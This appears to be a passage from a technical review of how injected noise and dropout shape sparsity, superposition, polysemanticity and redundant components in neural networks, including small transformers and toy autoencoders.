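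Filters like these make it easier to separate signal from noise because their responses to natural images are usually close to zero and occasionally very large (high excess kurtosis). Suppose one filter's response is 10 for 5% of images and 0 for the rest, while another's is 2.24 for half the images and −2.24 for the other half. Both have a mean squared response of 5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 3 removes nearly all the noise from the first filter's output and keeps the signal. The same threshold would remove most of the second filter's signal along with the noise.

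The evidence for specialisation is mostly visual. Pairwise similarity between filters did not capture it, because the random-looking filters of the noise-free network were closer to perpendicular than the structured ones. Bricken and colleagues found that noise caused less correlated changes in networks trained with more noise, but inactive neurons contribute almost nothing to that measure of correlation, so sparsity alone would lower it.

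### Taking the noise away

In another set of runs, Bricken and colleagues trained networks with noise for 800 epochs and then reduced the noise to zero over the next 800. The networks stayed sparse and reconstructed inputs as well as a network trained without noise. A ReLU neuron receives no gradient on inputs that leave it inactive, so training on the task alone is unlikely to make it respond to those inputs again.

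Networks that classified the embeddings also stayed sparser, though the effect was weaker. Without noise, 66% of neurons were active and accuracy on held-out images was 93.4%. Early noise of 0.1 and 0.3 reduced the share of active neurons to 55% and 45%, and both networks reached 94.3% accuracy. Sorting images into ten classes requires less detail than reconstructing them, so interference between neurons may matter less.

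The largest language test used a small, three-block version of GPT-2, a transformer. Bricken and colleagues trained it to predict the next token on WikiText-103 and added noise before the feed-forward layer in each block. They removed the noise after 200,000 steps and continued training to 1.7 million steps. The table shows the share of active neurons in each feed-forward layer at the end of training.

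| Early noise σ | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1% | 18.4% | 29.6% | 43.7% |
| 0.8 | 15.5% | 5.6% | 18.6% | 44.2% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 2.2% | 13.7% | 44.0% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 42.0% |

At σ = 3 the second layer used about an eighth as many neurons as it did without noise, with no loss of accuracy and no dead neurons. This is the paper's best evidence that noise can make a network sparser without harming it. These figures do not measure what any neuron responds to. Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which noise kept several features sharing one neuron.

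Removing noise abruptly can instead make a network perform worse. In *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026) trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, on tasks such as computing a sine curve and navigating a maze. Networks trained with enough noise before the activation function performed best when tested with noise, often at about the training level, and did worse without it. Networks trained with noise after the activation function performed best with none. A simple feedforward network trained on the sine curve with noise before the activation function also did better with noise than without it.

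The noise shifts the average output, and the rest of the network learns to subtract that shift. When the noise is removed, the subtraction becomes an error. Bricken and colleagues lowered the noise gradually and kept training, which gave the other weights time to readjust.

The recurrent network results also cast doubt on whether neurons should fire well clear of the threshold. Eckstein and Srinivasan trained single neurons to hold a constant output and found that, when noise before the activation function dominated, the neurons performed best close to the flat region, where the function blocks part of the noise. This agrees with the variance calculation above, in which lowering z always reduces a neuron's noise.

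### Dead neurons, dense solutions and other failures

#### AlexNet

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Bricken and colleagues trained it to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They added noise to the pixels for the first 1,000 epochs, gradually reduced it over the next 500, and then trained for 2,000 epochs without noise. Every network classified all the training images correctly. With the Adam optimiser, validation accuracy was 81.5% for the network trained without noise and between 54.0% and 64.8% for those trained with it.

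Even the weakest noise, σ = 0.5, seriously reduced accuracy, and the strongest, σ = 10, reduced it slightly less. Many neurons died, but this does not fully explain the damage. Plain SGD left no dead neurons, and the networks with early noise still performed worse, at 56% to 63% compared with 71%. Adding the noise after the convolutional layers reduced the harm but did not remove it, with accuracy ranging from 76% at σ = 0.5 to 70% at σ = 10. The paper suggests that the convolutional layers may be involved but does not identify a cause.

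#### How neurons die

The main autoencoder had no dead neurons after 800 epochs, but that probably depends on when training stopped. Bricken and colleagues trained a similar network with 1,000 neurons for much longer, using σ = 3. By epoch 800, its loss and the share of active neurons had levelled off, and almost no neurons were dead. With further training, about 92% of the neurons died, leaving roughly 80, but the loss did not change.

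The paper attributes the dead neurons to Adam's running averages of past gradients. When a neuron is inactive, Adam continues to change its weights using an out-of-date average. When the neuron fires again after a long inactive period, it can receive a very large update. Either change can leave the neuron dead, meaning inactive on every input. Larger batches reduced the number of dead neurons, since each neuron was more likely to fire on at least one example per batch. Fewer neurons died in networks trained on raw pixels, which have more varied structure than the embeddings.

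Removing the noise also killed some neurons. In single-layer networks, this happened from σ = 0.8 upwards in reconstruction and σ = 3 upwards in classification, but dead neurons accounted for only part of the sparsity. In classifiers with three hidden layers of 200 neurons trained with Adam, they accounted for almost all of it. With SGD, neurons died only in the last layer, and the networks were still almost as sparse. The main text reports that SparseAdam, a variant of Adam that does not update inactive neurons, also solved the problem, but according to the appendix, its neurons survived only until the noise was gone.

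#### A dense solution under SGD

SGD did not always produce sparsity. On the embeddings, when the batches were large or the learning rate was low, about half the neurons remained active and the biases barely moved. These networks reached the same training loss as the sparse ones.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that the noise averages out when each step uses many examples, which removes the pressures towards sparsity. But those pressures are part of the averaged loss, which doesn't change with batch size. The dense networks therefore suggest that, on this dataset, the averaged loss allows both dense and sparse solutions, and that jitter or the path of training helps determine which kind a network reaches.

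With raw pixels, by contrast, the network became sparse even with all 50,000 images in each batch and a low learning rate, and the sparse solution had the lower training and validation loss. The explicit regulariser appears to be enough to produce sparsity in this case.

#### Enlarging the signal

When Bricken and colleagues injected noise before the second or third layer of a classifier, the weights and biases in the preceding layers grew very large. This made the activations larger, so the noise mattered less, as in the earlier chain of three linear neurons. Noise on the input avoids the problem because training cannot rescale the data. In GPT-2, each block rescales its activations just before the feed-forward layer. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this rescaling, together with the connections that bypass each layer, may explain why noise caused so little trouble there.

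### Noise compared with a sparsity penalty

Sparse coding, a method from neuroscience, reaches sparse activity more directly by penalising the activations themselves. It represents an input x with activations aⱼ that minimise

½‖x − Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|

The second part is an L1 penalty. If the vectors vⱼ are perpendicular and have length 1, and activations cannot be negative, the solution is aⱼ = ReLU(vⱼ·x − λ), by the same calculation as for the Lasso. The shared negative bias in a noise-trained network acts much like −λ, except that training sets its size in response to the noise.

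Halving every activation and doubling the outgoing weights leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the L1 penalty, so sparse coding has to hold the length of the weights constant. The same change has no benefit with input noise, because the noise passes through both the incoming and outgoing weights.

Bricken and colleagues compared noise with an L1 penalty and with Top-k, which sets all but the k most active neurons to zero. With all three methods, sparser networks had worse reconstruction quality and more dead neurons. Dead neurons accounted for most of the sparsity under Top-k, but only part of it under noise or L1. The strongest L1 penalties produced Gabor filters but no centre-surround filters. Under Top-k, a few neurons with large, uniform weights dominated the activity, and others memorised individual training images.

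*Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) describes noise as an easy way to encourage sparsity. The thesis studies language models with a different method, sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split a model's dense activations into tens of thousands of features.

#### Earlier models with noise

Centre-surround filters had already appeared in a model of the retina. In *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons*, Karklin and Simoncelli (2011) optimised 100 model neurons to transmit as much information as possible about 16-by-16-pixel image patches. The model had noise on both its inputs and its outputs, and each neuron learned its own activation function. With substantial noise, the filters became centre-surround and the activation functions resembled a ReLU with a threshold. With almost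 no noise, the filters became oriented, like Gabor filters, and the activation functions became smooth.

That model also penalised firing and fixed the norm of each filter's weights, so noise was not the only possible source of sparsity. Bricken and colleagues removed both constraints, and sparse activity still emerged. They suggest that centre-surround filters suit noisy images because these filters cover a smaller area. That explanation is doubtful, since the effect of independent pixel noise on a filter depends on the norm of its weights, not its area. Karklin and Simoncelli's results also count against it, because their filters became smaller when the input noise decreased.

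Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, connected noise to sparsity penalties more directly. For noise added to the activations of an autoencoder with a linear output, they derived the exact penalty

Σⱼ (variance of the noise on neuron j) × ‖vⱼ‖²

If the variance is constant, the penalty falls only on the outgoing weights and gives neurons no reason to stay off. If the variance equals the activation, as it roughly does in some cortical neurons, the penalty becomes Σⱼ hⱼ‖vⱼ‖². This is an L1 penalty in which each activation counts according to its outgoing weights. (Their formula for noise on the inputs contained an error, which Bricken and colleagues later corrected with the help of the original authors.)

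Poole and colleagues also trained classifiers with two hidden layers of 1,200 ReLU neurons on MNIST. The network without noise made 154 test errors. Dropout reduced this to 110, noise with variance proportional to the mean activation to 92, and Gaussian noise of constant variance to 85. All three kinds of noise made both layers sparser and their neurons less correlated. The constant-variance noise produced the sparsest second layer, although the formula above gives it no direct effect on sparsity. That formula covers only one hidden layer. In the deeper network, noise from the first layer also passed through the second layer's ReLUs, where the pressure on neurons to stay off applies.

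### Evidence from larger networks

Research since 2025 has tested parts of this account in larger networks without repeating the original experiments. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, examined a convolutional network with about 13 million parameters. It had learned only to remove noise from ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. They averaged the activity of each of the 512 channels in its middle block over the whole image and measured sparsity with the participation ratio,

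(Σⱼ aⱼ)² / (512 × Σⱼ aⱼ²)

which equals k/512 if k channels are equally active and the others are silent. For most images the ratio was about 0.2 to 0.3. Some channels responded to many images, while others were specialised, for example for dog faces or a bird on a branch. Across the dataset the network used every channel, so dead neurons did not cause the sparsity.

This extends the link between denoising and specialised units well beyond the small autoencoders. It also shows that convolutional layers can work with noisy training, at least when the task is to remove the noise. But Kadkhodaie and colleagues didn't compare the network with a version trained without noise. Activity in the middle block also collapsed as the input noise approached zero, so this network's sparse code, unlike the autoencoders', depends on having noise to remove.

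Sparse activity can appear without injected noise. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements showing that only a small share of feed-forward neurons are active in standard transformers, including T5. In the small GPT-2 model, too, only 17% to 30% of neurons were active without noise. Bricken and colleagues conclude from their noise-free baselines that networks do not usually become sparse, but their transformer is an exception.

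Peng and colleagues attribute the sparsity to flat minima, which minibatch noise helps training find. They prove that, in ReLU layers, the share of active neurons equals a measure of flatness divided by the product of the squared size of the layer's inputs and the squared gradients on its activations. During training, that product grew faster than the flatness measure, so the share fell. Because the formula is an identity, it does not establish which quantity drives the others. Peng and colleagues then made three changes to the architecture, one of which strengthened the gradient noise reaching the feed-forward layers. Together, the changes improved sparsity at test time by at least 36% over ordinary transformers on ImageNet and C4, a large collection of web text, but that figure does not isolate the contribution of noise.

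Adding noise while fine-tuning pretrained language models gives less consistent results. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments on five models, including versions of Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B. The noise made activations sparser in only some of them, and the paper suggests that the effect depends on the architecture.

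## Whether features line up with neurons, share them or are copied

A layer with sparse activations can still be hard to interpret if its few active neurons each respond to several unrelated features. Noise can change how features are divided among neurons, but only some kinds of noise affect individual neurons differently from other directions in the layer's activation space.

### Which noise singles out individual neurons

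Take a network with a linear hidden layer h = W₁x and the output W₂(h + ε), where ε is independent Gaussian noise with the same variance in every neuron. Now rotate the hidden layer with a rotation matrix R and let the next layer undo the rotation, so that W₁ becomes RW₁ and W₂ becomes W₂Rᵀ. The output is then

W₂Rᵀ(RW₁x + ε) = W₂W₁x + W₂Rᵀε

The only change is that Rᵀε replaces ε, and the two have the same distribution. The averaged loss is therefore the same for every rotation, at any noise level and with any loss function, so a network with one feature per neuron has no advantage over a network in which every neuron responds to a mixture of features.

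A ReLU breaks this symmetry, and so does noise that is stronger on some neurons than others, as in nested dropout, which removes later neurons more often than earlier ones. Noise that is non-Gaussian or depends on the activations can also break it.

The choice of axes matters a lot to people who interpret networks neuron by neuron. *Network Dissection* (2017), which matched single units in image classifiers to visual concepts, found that rotating a layer's axes destroyed the match. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, seemed to make units much less interpretable. The paper suggests this is because rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

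#### Correlated noise

Khalfaoui, Boyd and Vert (2019), in *Adaptive structured noise injection for shallow and deep neural networks*, calculated how correlations in multiplicative noise affect the penalty. They multiply the activations x by random Gaussian factors with mean 1 and covariance λΣ. For a linear readout w·x with squared error, their first lemma gives the added loss as

λ wᵀ(C ⊙ Σ)w

where C is the covariance of the activations, centred on zero, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. With independent noise, Σ is the identity matrix and the formula gives dropout's penalty again.

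If every entry of Σ is 1, all neurons receive the same random factor, and the noise multiplies the whole prediction by that factor. The penalty becomes λwᵀCw, which depends only on the predictions, so rotating the layer doesn't change it. The second lemma shows that this penalty equals a ridge penalty on whitened activations, which are activations transformed to be uncorrelated with variance 1.

Adaptive structured noise injection (ASNI) sets Σ = C, so neurons with correlated activations receive correlated noise. The third lemma states that, for independent noise and for ASNI, the entries of C ⊙ Σ are non-negative and their sum stays the same under rotation. Khalfaoui and colleagues suggest that the best rotation may therefore push some entries to zero. Under ASNI the entries are the squared covariances, so pushing some to zero would make neurons less correlated. They acknowledge that the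 argument is not rigorous, partly because w has to rotate too.

The ASNI penalty can be lower when neurons are correlated and mix features. Suppose two independent features have variances 4 and 1, and each has its own neuron and its own output. The ASNI penalty, summed over both outputs, is λ(4² + 1²) = 17λ. After a 45-degree rotation, both neurons have variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, but the penalty falls to λ(2.5² + 2.5²) = 12.5λ. With independent noise, the penalty is 5λ in both cases.

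When Khalfaoui and colleagues trained digit classifiers with two hidden layers, correlations between neurons fell faster and further with noise than without it, especially with ASNI. ASNI also gave sparser activations than dropout. With 1,024 neurons in the first hidden layer, test accuracy was 96.2% without noise, 97.6% with dropout and 98.1% with ASNI. But when they applied noise to only one layer, dropout did not always reduce correlations.

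Lower correlation between neurons is weak evidence that features line up with neurons. If two independent features have equal variances, any rotation of them onto two neurons leaves the neurons uncorrelated, even when both neurons respond to both features.

Noise can also scale with the activations without favoring the neuron axes. *RotationOut as a Regularization Method for Neural Network* (Hu and Póczos, 2019) adds noise by rotating the activation vector x through random angles, so the noise on each neuron comes from the activations of the others. For D neurons, the noise covariance is proportional to (‖x‖²I − xxᵀ)/(D − 1). This matrix rotates with x, so the resulting quadratic penalty has no preferred axes. Dropout's covariance, with entries proportional to xⱼ², stays diagonal in the neuron basis when x rotates.

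### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed noise

Independent noise ε with variance σ² adds a penalty of σ²‖w‖² to the squared error of a linear readout w, whatever the noise distribution. This penalty is therefore the same whether the readout uses one neuron or spreads the same ‖w‖ over several. The two cases can differ in the fourth moment, the average of (w·ε)⁴, which is more sensitive to rare large errors.

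For noise with excess kurtosis κ, the average of εᵢ⁴ is (3 + κ)σ⁴. Multiplying out (w·ε)⁴ leaves only the terms in which each noise value appears an even number of times:

average of (w·ε)⁴ = (3 + κ)σ⁴ Σᵢ wᵢ⁴ + 3σ⁴ Σᵢ≠ⱼ wᵢ²wⱼ² = σ⁴(3‖w‖⁴ + κ Σᵢ wᵢ⁴)

Gaussian noise has κ = 0, so the fourth moment depends only on the length of w. For other noise it also depends on Σᵢ wᵢ⁴. If w has length 1, this sum is 1 when all the weight is on one neuron and 1/k when it is spread evenly over k neurons. The table gives the fourth moment in units of σ⁴.

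| Noise | Excess kurtosis | One neuron | Two neurons | Ten neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two values, +σ or −σ | −2 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Laplace (heavy-tailed) | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

With two-valued noise, a feature on one neuron always has an error of +σ or −σ. If the feature is spread over two neurons with weights of about 0.71, the two noise values cancel half the time and otherwise add up to an error of about 1.41σ in size. The variance is σ² in both cases, but the fourth moment is twice as large with two neurons because the error varies in size.

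Whether a lower fourth moment reduces the loss depends on the loss function. If the loss grows faster than the square of the error, two-valued noise favours placing a feature on one neuron, while heavy-tailed noise favours spreading it across several. In logistic regression, the fourth moment enters the averaged loss with a coefficient proportional to q(1 − q)(1 − 6q(1 − q)), where q is the predicted probability. The coefficient is positive when q is above about 0.79 or below 0.21 and negative in between, so two-valued noise favours spreading when predictions are uncertain. The effect is of order σ⁴, so it is small when the noise is weak.

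### Why dropout favours copies

Dropout has a stronger effect, which appears already in the variance. Suppose a feature has strength s and the direction u, where u has length 1, and a linear readout uses the same direction. Each activation is then suⱼ, and dropout's penalty becomes

p/(1 − p) × s² Σⱼ uⱼ⁴

The sum is 1 for one neuron and ½ for two, so using two neurons halves the penalty, as it did for the duplicate neurons earlier. Dropout at p = 0.5 removes the feature completely half the time when one neuron carries it, but only a quarter of the time when two do.

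This is a preference for copying features, which is different from mixing them. If no other feature uses the two neurons, both are monosemantic and one duplicates the other. Spreading a feature over two neurons no longer reduces the total noise when two features have to share them. For example, two features could have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each with its own linear output. When only the first feature is present, dropout adds half as much noise to its output as it would with a single neuron. But it adds an equal amount to the absent feature's output, so the total is the same as with one neuron per feature.

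Marshall and Kirchner (2024) give a broader argument for redundancy in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*. If dropout erases a fraction D of the neurons in each of N layers, a code without redundancy keeps only (1 − D)ᴺ of its original capacity. A redundant code lets later layers correct the losses, so its capacity can stay at (1 − D) of the original through every layer. With D = 20% and five layers, the code without redundancy keeps 33% of its capacity, while the redundant code can keep 80%.

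They also trained image autoencoders with different dropout rates and measured the eigenvalues of the activation covariance, which give the variance along each principal direction. The eigenvalues fell off faster with higher dropout, as expected if neurons carry redundant information. They argue that spreading information across neurons discourages monosemantic neurons. The eigenvalues can't show whether this is true, because they stay the same when the layer's activations are rotated. Two exact copies of a monosemantic neuron would also produce one large eigenvalue and one of zero.

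Evidence from image classifiers suggests that neurons can be both clear and redundant. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compared networks trained on a subset of ImageNet with and without 40% dropout. It scored each neuron in the next-to-last layer using the 50 images that activated it most. Clarity is higher when those images resemble one another. Dropout raised both clarity and redundancy between neurons in VGG networks, an older convolutional design, but had little effect in ResNets.

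Copying a feature also differs from building one out of several neurons that must all be active together. *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (2020) argues that dropout suppresses these combined features, and more strongly when they need more neurons. If dropout removes each neuron with probability 0.5, a feature that needs five neurons survives in an average of 1 in 32 draws, while at least one of five copies survives in 31 of 32.

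### Dropout in a toy autoencoder

A layer with few neurons has no room for copies. The forum post *Superposition and Dropout* tested this case by adding dropout to the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ dropout(Wx) + b)

Each entry of x is a feature. It is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss weights the squared error on each feature by that feature's importance, which falls exponentially from one feature to the next. One version has five features and two hidden neurons, and another has 20 features and five neurons.

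Without dropout, the smaller network represented only the two most important features when features were dense, and arranged all five in a pentagon when they were very sparse. With dropout, it never represented all five, and at most arranged features in opposite pairs, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), that lined up with the neurons. The larger network also showed less superposition with dropout when features were sparse.

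However, dropout slightly increased superposition when features were dense and unequally important, because it made the network represent less important features weakly instead of ignoring them. When features were equally important, dropout only reduced superposition.

Dropout also made the reconstructions worse, and longer training did not eliminate the difference. A lower rate of 0.15 gave intermediate results for both superposition and performance. As a control, the post also reports a network trained without dropout only until it matched the worse performance. This network still had much more superposition, so poor performance alone does not explain the difference.

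#### Why the pentagon disappears

In a reply to a comment, the author suggests that dropout varies the direction of each feature, so features cannot be packed as tightly. In the pentagon, for example, one feature has the direction (1, 0) and a neighbour has (0.31, 0.95). Suppose only the neighbour is present and dropout at p = 0.5 removes the second neuron. The remaining activation doubles, giving (0.62, 0). Before the biases are added, the network then outputs 0.62 for the first feature, which is absent, and 0.19 for the neighbour.

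The post also proposes that a feature spread over more neurons is more likely to lose at least one of them. That is true, but each loss is also smaller, and in the calculation above this more than makes up for the higher frequency. The damage comes from errors in other features' outputs.

#### Why the features line up

The post attributes the alignment to a privileged basis, which explains why the features' angle can matter but not why they settle on the axes instead of, say, halfway between them.

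The averaged loss does not provide the missing reason in a simple case where two neurons represent two opposite pairs of features. In this case, p = 0.5, there are no biases, and one feature is present at strength 1. The weights are scaled so that the output is correct when neither neuron is dropped.

- If the pairs lie on the axes, the output is correct half the time and the feature is lost half the time, so the average squared error is ½.
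- If the pairs lie at 45 degrees, both neurons survive a quarter of the time, with no error. Half the time only one survives, and the output contains half of the true feature and half of an absent one, for an error of ¼ + ¼. A quarter of the time both neurons drop out and the error is 1. The average is again ½.

Every angle in between gives the same result. When two features from different pairs are present at strengths 1 and 0.5, the error is slightly lower at 45 degrees (0.56 compared with 0.63).

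The jitter in the updates is a more promising explanation. When each feature lies on a neuron's axis, dropping one neuron doesn't move the weights. The surviving neuron gives the correct output, so its error and gradient are zero. The dropped neuron receives no gradient, and the surviving neuron has no connection to the missing feature. When the features lie at 45 degrees to the axes, dropping one neuron leaves errors in two outputs, and the surviving neuron's weights move. Training would then keep shifting a mixed arrangement at random until the features reached the axes.

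This would be the same kind of implicit bias that label noise produces in products of weights. One could test this by averaging each update over many dropout masks, as Wei and colleagues did for language models.

#### Fewer features in larger networks

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also found that dropout reduces superposition, using networks whose true features are unknown. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculate each learned feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is

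F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. Dropout systematically lowered this measure, and Bereska and colleagues interpret dropout as a limit on capacity.

This fits Marshall and Kirchner's account, because redundancy can rise as superposition falls. If every feature needs two neurons for redundancy, a layer of ten neurons has room for five features at right angles instead of ten. F doesn't measure whether single neurons become easier to interpret, because it counts features regardless of which neurons carry them.

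### Features that share a neuron by accident

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incidental polysemanticity* that two features can end up on the same neuron by chance, even when plenty of neurons are free. Features can therefore share a neuron even when noise pushes each of them onto a single neuron.

The model is an autoencoder with n features, m neurons and no biases. Feature i has an encoding vector Wᵢ, with one weight per neuron. Only one feature is present at a time, and when it is feature i, the output for feature j is ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ). Training also applies an L1 penalty of strength λ to the activations.

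Ignoring other features and constant factors, the reconstruction error pushes each weight of Wᵢ up at a rate of (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) times the weight, while the penalty pushes it down at the fixed rate λ. A weight therefore grows only if it is larger than

λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)

For the encoding (0.7, 0.5) with λ = 0.15, the threshold is 0.15/0.26, or about 0.58, so the larger weight grows and the smaller one shrinks. As the encoding approaches length 1, the threshold rises and eliminates more weights until one neuron is left. In this winner-take-all dynamic, the remaining neuron is usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight.

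Two features collide if their largest initial weights are on the same neuron, which happens with probability 1/m. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, about n²/(2m) collisions are expected. In half of them, the two weights have the same sign, so each feature activates the other's output, and the resulting error pushes at least one of them off the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so each feature makes the other's pre-activation negative, which the ReLU sets to zero, and both features can stay without adding error. This leaves about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons, and the experiments agreed with this estimate.

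With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the formula predicts two or three polysemantic neurons. With 10,000 neurons, it predicts about 0.25. Collisions become rare only when the number of neurons is on the order of the square of the number of features, so giving a layer as many neurons as features is not enough to make them rare.

#### When noise replaces the L1 penalty

The forum post covers only the L1 penalty. A later paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024), adds another cause, noise on the neurons that has negative excess kurtosis. The fourth-moment calculation suggests this is because such noise can favor keeping a feature on one neuron over spreading it across several, so it can take over the role of the L1 penalty. But the calculation treats each feature separately and includes nothing that would steer two features to different neurons.

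Polysemantic neurons therefore don't establish superposition. Superposition is the stronger claim that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and Shi and colleagues note that establishing it requires showing that a decoder can recover that many features.

Incidental sharing depends on the starting weights and the path of training, so changing that path might prevent it. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that toy models could become more monosemantic without any increase in loss if training reached a different local minimum. The more monosemantic minima had moderately negative biases. Strong input noise also produced negative biases in Bricken and colleagues' autoencoders, but that does not establish that noise leads to the same minima.

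*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes, but does not test, a way to use noise to separate features that share a neuron. The method duplicates the neuron, halves the outgoing weights, adds a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and continues training. The aim is for each copy to keep one of the features.

#### What happens when features occur together

A commenter on the post objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. If two features share a neuron with opposite signs and both are present at strength 1, they cancel, so both outputs are zero and the squared error is 2. If each feature is present independently with probability q, sharing adds 2q² to the average loss, which is 0.0002 for q = 1% and 0.02 for q = 10%. The commenter predicted that incidental polysemanticity would probably vanish if features occurred together often enough and training ran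 long enough.

The authors agreed that the effect needed measuring, but defended the assumption as fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most of the time. The numbers above support this view for rare features, since the pressure to separate them falls with the square of their frequency.

The commenter also asked why the model needs the L1 penalty, since opposite features can share a neuron without it. The authors answered that without the penalty the hidden layer has no preferred axes, so it means little to call a particular neuron polysemantic.

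Overlap can have the opposite effect in sparse autoencoders. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows that units become polysemantic when features are likely to occur together, even if the features are not positively correlated. A sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct activations with few active units, and representing a frequent combination with one unit instead of two can reduce the number active. The commenter's prediction may therefore hold for Lecomte and colleagues' model but not for networks in general.

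### Backup components in language models

A commenter on the toy dropout experiment suggested that dropout might reduce superposition inside a layer while creating redundant components elsewhere. Language models contain components that seem to act as backups, but the evidence that dropout causes them is weak.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported the best-known example of this redundancy, in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to" with the right name. A few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, copy that name to the output. When the researchers disabled all these "name mover" heads, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

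Of the eight backup heads with the largest effect, four closely resembled the original name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two followed different patterns. Most redundancy of this kind is therefore inexact. The paper's hypothesis is that dropout during training caused this redundancy by making the model robust to missing parts.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) disabled single attention layers in language models and found that another layer often compensated, even in models trained without any form of dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation after removing single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. This compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the removed head's original effect.

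Some of this compensation needs no backup component. Rushing and Nanda trace part of it to the final LayerNorm, which divides the model's internal state by a measure of its size. If removing a head shrinks that size from 10 to 9, every other component's contribution grows by 11% with no change in its behaviour. Another part comes from small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head's output and stop when the head is removed.

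The size of the apparent repair also depends on how researchers disable a component. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each intervention as a dose along a direction in the model. Setting a value to zero gives a different dose from setting it to its dataset average, and some doses fall outside the range that occurs on normal inputs. A weak overall effect after disabling a component therefore doesn't suffice to show that the model holds a second copy.

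Dropout may still add to the redundancy that arises without it. Testing this requires models that differ only in dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained such models in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. They used BERT, which fills in masked words, and two versions of Pythia, which predicts the next token, one with 160 million parameters and one with 1.4 billion. Each model saw its data only once, so there was little overfitting for dropout to prevent.

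Models trained without dropout had a lower loss, did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and were marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training also gave worse results than using none.

Liu and colleagues then tried to change facts stored in the BERT models, on the reasoning that a fact stored in one place should be easier to edit. They shuffled the objects of known relations, trained each editing method on most of the phrasings of a fact and tested it on the rest. They used two methods:

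- MEND, which turns the gradient from a new fact into a change to the model's weights, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout once pretraining had gone on long enough. The difference was small but statistically significant across five random seeds.
- ReFT, which leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations within a small subspace, showed no significant difference.

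Liu and colleagues hypothesise that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so that a change to the weights misses some of them. That would match the calculation in which dropout reduces the penalty for storing copies. But they did not look for the copies, and the models without dropout were also better language models, which might by itself make them easier to edit. Disabling components in these matched models would test more directly whether dropout creates backups.

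The question may matter less for current large language models, since developers have largely stopped using dropout in pretraining. Liu and colleagues note that the dropout rate fell from 0.3 in the original transformer to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and that recent open models such as LLaMA do not report using it. Backup behaviour in models trained without dropout must have another cause.

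## Which cues in the data survive different kinds of noise

Input noise hides some properties of the data more than others, and a network trained on noisy inputs comes to rely on the ones that remain visible. In photographs, Gaussian noise mostly hides fine detail, because fine detail accounts for little of the pixel variance.

### Noise as a filter

Suppose the data vary independently along several directions, with variance λ along one of them. Training adds noise of variance σ² in that direction, and a linear denoiser multiplies the noisy value by a factor a to estimate the clean one. Its average squared error is

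(1 − a)²λ + a²σ²

The first term is the signal lost by shrinking, and the second is the noise let through. The error is smallest at

a = λ/(λ + σ²)

With signal variances of 4, 1 and 0.1 and a noise variance of 1 in every direction, the factors are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.09. The denoiser keeps most of the strongest direction and very little of the weakest, even if the weakest is the one that a later task needs. Noise that is unequal across directions gives a different result:

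| Signal variance | Factor with noise variance 1 | Unequal noise variance | Factor with unequal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

A network with a narrow hidden layer can represent only some of the directions. Representing a direction lowers the average squared error by λ²/(λ + σ²). With equal noise, the reductions for the three directions are 3.2, 0.5 and 0.009, so a linear network with one hidden neuron represents the strongest direction, as it would without noise. With the unequal noise, the reductions are 0.67, 0.91 and 0.05, so the network represents the second direction instead.

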